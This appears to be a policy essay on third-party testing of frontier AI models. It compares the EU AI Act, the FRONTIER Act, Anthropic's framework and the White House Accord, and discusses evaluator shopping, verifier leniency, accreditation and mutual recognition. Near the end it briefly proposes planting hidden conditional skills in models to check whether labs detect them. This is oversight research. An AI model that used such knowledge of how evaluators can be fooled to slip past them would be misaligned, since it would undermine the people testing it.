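For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks.

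Of these, 179 also met set criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response on the public record. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and attributed it to the finding. The researchers documented some uptake in policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in just one case.

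The 86% measures the lack of a public response. Some companies have probably fixed faults without announcing it, since describing a repair may show attackers where to look next. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the share they ignored would be 43%. Outsiders and regulators without the power to ask companies can't tell how close that is to the truth.

The study also has no comparison group of testers who could compel a response, so it can't show how much more often companies would act if they faced a fine. The Gujarat trial hints that penalties matter, because honest audits there mostly changed the factories that expected one.

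Testers without legal power may not get access to a model. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without a test by the UK's AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relaying a Financial Times report, says this was the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. American organisations got access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had access.

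Anthropic has not publicly confirmed its reasons. It had some cause to be wary, since the US government had temporarily restricted exports of two of its models in June. But at about the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on 9 September Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic had therefore turned away a government tester and invited in another organisation within about a week. AISI could not insist on access because it tests by agreement with developers.

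Some useful powers stop short of a ban. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper, suggests that evaluators recommend a period for repairs and then check whether the developer has made them. It also discusses exit clauses, which let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause makes companies more willing to take part, but it also lets them hide a bad result. A law that made testing compulsory would remove the main argument for exit clauses, because companies would no longer need to be persuaded to take part.

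### What the laws and proposals require

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The European Commission's AI Office can run its own evaluation or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can fine a developer or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the Act, the Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026.

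The EU's voluntary Code of Practice lists biological and cyber misuse among the risks to evaluate and calls for outside evaluators. A developer may go without them if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches and finds nobody qualified. Charnock and colleagues object that the code does not specify what "appropriate" access means in practice.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), US House bill H.R. 9925, would set duties by company size. A developer that earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A developer that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

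The bill does not require either of them to run a misuse test. But a verifier applying for a licence must submit its benchmarks and methods, and the department can grant the licence only if it finds every part of the plan adequate. Officials could therefore refuse to license a verifier that never tests for misuse.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes misuse. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available. The definition excludes information that is available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The baseline for uplift is therefore roughly a world without AI models, so a developer could not claim the exclusion because a rival's model gives the same answers.

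The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September its main author, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets, it will have to start again.

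The two versions differ on state law. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, that text would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The new version would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict.

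Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes a compulsory misuse test for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test their models in Amodei's four areas, which include biological and cyber misuse. Each would also have to start engaging an outside evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would examine the models and publish a review of the company's risk report.

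An outside verdict would take longer under the FRONTIER Act. The department would have 180 days to write its rules, developers could wait a year after the first licence to hire a verifier, and the verifier would have to report at least every six months. Even if the department issued the first licence on the day it finished the rules, the first report might not arrive until two years after enactment.

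The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. Their promises included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Because either one is enough, a company could keep this promise by having an auditor read its procedures without anyone testing a model.

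| | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's framework | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Act in force, code voluntary | Bill under revision | Company proposal | Voluntary pledge |
| Who tests or audits | Developer, outside evaluators under the code, and the AI Office if it chooses | Auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Developer and outside evaluator | Outside auditor or evaluator |
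| Who selects and pays | Developer, except for the AI Office's own evaluations | Developer | Developer at first, with random assignment and a pooled fund as options | Left to the company |
| What they examine | The model's most serious risks | Compliance with the framework, and whether it is adequate | Four risks, and the developer's risk report | Safety practices |
| Compulsory misuse test | Yes, as part of model evaluation | No, only an audit and a review | Yes, by the developer | No |
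| What is published | Summaries, where needed to deal with the risk | Summaries and redacted reports | Summary of results, and the evaluator's review | Nothing legally required |
| After a bad result | Fine, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Recommended repairs, or suspension if the danger is imminent | Options include fines, a ban on further releases and limits on models already in use | No legal consequence |

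Two California bills from 2025 dealt mainly with who may test. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI, and that certified developers get a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency. Neither bill required a misuse test.

### A government tester

A government laboratory can hold security clearances, and a law can give it a right of access that no private group has. It can also give the officials who decide about a release findings that are too sensitive to publish. These are strong reasons to have a government tester for the classified part of any misuse test.

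The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. This creates a danger of political favouritism, because the secretary belongs to the president's cabinet and runs a department that also promotes American business.

The bill limits this power. The secretary must find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, though a provisional order can come before that finding and last up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The developer can challenge the order in court. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds.

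Two gaps remain. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the secretary has already published relevant methods, so a secretary who publishes none could block a model without testing it. Also, except on constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one is issued, so a developer could lose 45 days of sales before a judge examines the order.

Anthropic offers a stricter limit as one option. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. It would need to show one of the following:

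- The developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's or evaluator's own assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

Under another option, the agency would also have to go to court to get a remedy. These limits would make political abuse harder. But if the evaluator missed a danger that government scientists had found, the agency could not act as long as the paperwork was in order.

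The American testing centre, which the White House reportedly told to stop publishing, had little protection from political pressure. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has not formally authorised the centre. The executive branch created it and has been able to rename and redirect it without a vote.

A June 2026 draft bill would have written the centre into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. That would pay for about 50 laboratory trials a year at the Active Site trial's cost of $1.9 million, so money would not be the main limit on its work. The centre would still have to compete for staff with developers, who can pay far more, and it could not quickly hire more people when several companies release models in the same month.

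### Licensed private testers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a well-known case for private oversight in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their scheme, a government decides what outcomes it wants from AI companies and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find better methods, and the government checks their results and can withdraw their licences.

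Their premise is that legislatures and agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules. This was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. AISI and its American counterpart have since found serious flaws that developers had missed, so governments can build this expertise. But few have done so, and the American centre's troubles show how easily a government can stop making good use of it.

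The next premise is that self-regulation does not hold companies accountable to the public. The Belfer Center's count supports this, since companies could leave most serious findings publicly unanswered without penalty.

A harder premise to defend is that the government can tell whether a private regulator is achieving the desired outcome. This may work for fraud, because victims report it and an agency can compare the number of cases from year to year, but it works badly for epidemics. Suppose a lenient verifier clears five models, each with a 1% chance per year of contributing to a disaster. There is about a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster, and during that time its record will look the same as a strict verifier's.

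The FRONTIER Act defines an acceptable model as one whose expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model brings $100 billion of benefits a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, its benefits are twice the expected harm and it would seem to pass. Many voters would reject that trade-off. Under the bill, a private company hired by the developer would be the first to judge whether a model is acceptable.

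Finally, the scheme assumes that competition will make private regulators better. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, argues in its press release on the FRONTIER Act that no fixed set of rules can keep up with the technology. It praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers that can improve their methods, and for letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate.

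Competition between verifiers could weaken testing because developers are the customers. A developer may prefer a verifier that works faster or knows more about biology, which is the kind of competition Hadfield and Clark want. But it may also prefer one that finds fewer faults. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high.

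Licensing can deter leniency if the risk of losing the licence is large enough. Suppose being lenient would earn a verifier an extra $5 million a year, and its licence is worth $40 million. Leniency is profitable unless the chance of being caught in any year is above 12.5%. A government that waited for a disaster would almost never reach that figure. If it instead re-checked one report in five, and a re-check always exposed leniency, a verifier that wrote two lenient reports a year would have a 36% chance of being caught that year.

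The FRONTIER Act would let the department order such re-checks at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, but the bill does not require any. This is a serious omission, because verifiers' incentive to be honest depends on how often the department uses this power.

The market may also be too small for the threat of revocation to be credible. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had run 68% of them internally. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received money from the developers they helped to evaluate. If only two verifiers could assess biological misuse, an official would hesitate to shut one down and leave every developer dependent on the other.

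Verifiers could also gain influence over the department that licenses them, because it would rely on them for information about the models and might hire its own experts from their staff. Under the bill, the GAO would report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence from the industry, which gives some protection.

Lawsuits would do little to keep verifiers honest under this bill, because it makes them immune from claims over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries that result from wilful misconduct. Some protection is arguably justified, since one disaster could bankrupt any verifier and nobody might apply for a licence without it. But near-complete immunity makes re-checks even more important.

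SB 813 would have protected developers themselves. This is harder to justify because a certificate from a lenient body could take away a victim's best claim. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Anthropic's framework states that compliance with a federal scheme should not give a developer immunity or a presumption against liability.

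A private verifier also has no power to stop a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, it can recommend repairs, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting the advice, although later regulations might. The verifier must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it believes a catastrophe is imminent. A model with plainly inadequate safeguards could therefore stay on sale because no attack seemed imminent. Fathom supports the bill but asks for powers to make companies close such gaps earlier.

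### Accredited testers and an auditor of auditors

A mixed system would let private laboratories do much of the testing while public bodies check the laboratories and make the final decision. Accreditation is an established way to do part of the checking. The international standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditation body visits a laboratory and examines whether it:

- deals with threats to its impartiality;
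- employs competent people;
- uses methods that suit their purpose;
- estimates the uncertainty in its results;
- keeps records good enough for somebody to repeat the test;
- compares its results with those of other laboratories.

Accreditation covers named kinds of test, so a laboratory might have it for simulated cyberattacks but not for trials with biology novices. An auditor of a developer's procedures would need accreditation under a different standard, because judging records takes different skills from running a test. A law that requires only "an accredited third party" could let a procedures auditor sign off on a biological risk it could not measure.

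Misuse testing does not fit the standard easily. An accreditor can check a chemical laboratory by sending it a sample with a known amount of lead, but there is no AI model with a known misuse potential. One substitute is to give every laboratory the same model and compare the results. When the institutes in Singapore, the UK and the US did this with Llama-3.1 405B, they found a scoring fault that checking their staff's qualifications would probably not have revealed.

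An accreditor could also train models to have harmless but unusual skills that appear only under certain conditions, and see whether each laboratory finds them. A laboratory that missed most of these skills could not be trusted to clear a real model. Finding them would be weaker evidence that a laboratory is good, since a real dangerous ability may be harder to bring out than a planted one.

Accreditation shows that a laboratory can do honest work, but not that it always does; Gujarat's auditors, for example, were certified. An "auditor of auditors" therefore inspects finished work. American accounting has had one since 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after Enron collapsed. The board examines a selection of each firm's audits and can fine the firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

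*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. An oversight body would designate the verifiers and receive the full report and record of each evaluation, including confidential material. A verification fund would keep a "protected reserve" to pay for work by someone who took no part in the original evaluation. The public would get a statement with required sections on what the verifier examined, the overall result and its limitations. A company that builds products on another firm's model would learn how the model performed in the company's own setting without seeing the developer's secrets.

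Without the fund, an oversight body with a small budget might stop re-checking when money got tight. The body also needs the full record, because the public statement would not show how hard the tester had tried.

A mixed system also lets a law separate designing a test from running it, though Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the boundary is sometimes blurred. A laboratory that writes its own questions can make the test easy without breaking any rule. If a government institute issued the questions, private laboratories could run the unclassified ones and government staff could run the classified ones. The oversight body could then compare laboratories on the same material.

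With so many bodies involved, each may blame another after an attack. The developer will point to the laboratory's report, the laboratory to its accreditation, and the accreditor to the regulator's questions. A law can reduce this by requiring one official to sign the decision to allow or restrict a model and give reasons that a court can review. Using several bodies will also cost more than using a single tester, and five or so frontier developers may be too few to support a large system. The system could start with a handful of laboratories and one public body that accredits them and re-checks their work.

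A mix of government and private testing looks better than either alone, mainly because the two have different faults. A minister who wants a favourable result would have to influence a private laboratory as well as the government's own, and a private laboratory that wants to please a developer would face a public inspector. But this depends on who chooses the private laboratory. If the developer does, the laboratory can profit from being lenient, and the inspector has to catch leniency that the law could have discouraged by giving someone else the choice.

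### Accepting another country's test

Developers sell the same model in many countries, and repeating every test in each country would be wasteful. Other industries avoid this through mutual recognition, in which one country accepts results from another's testers. Members of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation signed an arrangement in 2000 under which accreditation bodies inspect one another, so that regulators can rely on foreign laboratories. For example, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts foreign laboratories for toy testing if they have this kind of accreditation.

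AI testing has no such arrangement yet, and the need for one is growing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked for new models to be kept from AISI until the US had tested them. A senior US official defended the request, saying that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If other countries get access only after release, they will have to rely on the American result or decide without one.

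Before relying on it, the UK would need to know several things:

- whether the Americans tested the version on sale in Britain, with the same safeguards;
- which attackers and targets they had in mind;
- how many attempts, what software and how large a computing budget they used;
- what score they would have treated as dangerous;
- who chose the tester, and who could have changed or suppressed its findings;
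- whether they would pass on later incidents and retests.

A country that accepts another country's test can easily overlook which targets the test covered. A tester in Washington may examine whether a model can break into American power companies, but never test it against the software that runs British hospitals or Kenyan mobile payments. An intelligence agency might even want a model to remain good at attacking foreign systems. The accepting country should therefore run a few tests of its own on whatever the original left out.

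A secret test such as the American cyber benchmark can hardly meet these conditions for most countries. Close intelligence partners might share the details with one another, but other countries would have only the verdict.

American toy safety rules offer a precedent for protecting testers from political pressure. The Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts laboratories that a foreign government owns only if they meet extra conditions, including that no other part of that government can unduly influence their results. By that standard, the UK could reasonably hesitate to rely on an American centre that the White House reportedly told to stop publishing. The US could have the same concern about AISI, which is part of a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

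Mutual recognition also removes a second chance to catch a mistake. Suppose each of two countries' testers would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it only 4% of the time, but with mutual recognition a single miss would let the model through in both countries. In practice, the benefit of a second test is smaller, because testers who use the same questions tend to make the same mistakes. A sensible compromise would be for two countries to test each major model with different methods, and for other countries to accept the results but keep the right to re-check them.

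Countries should also be able to withdraw their trust. European regulators normally rely heavily on American aircraft certification, but they carried out their own review before letting the 737 MAX fly again.

Governments would find it easier to accept each other's test results than each other's release decisions. Suppose American testers report that a model completed a simulated attack in 60 of 200 attempts (30%), and the US allows the release because its limit is 50%. A country with a limit of 20% could use the same result to restrict the model, without repeating the test. The two governments would have to agree on how to measure the model, but not on how much danger their citizens should accept.
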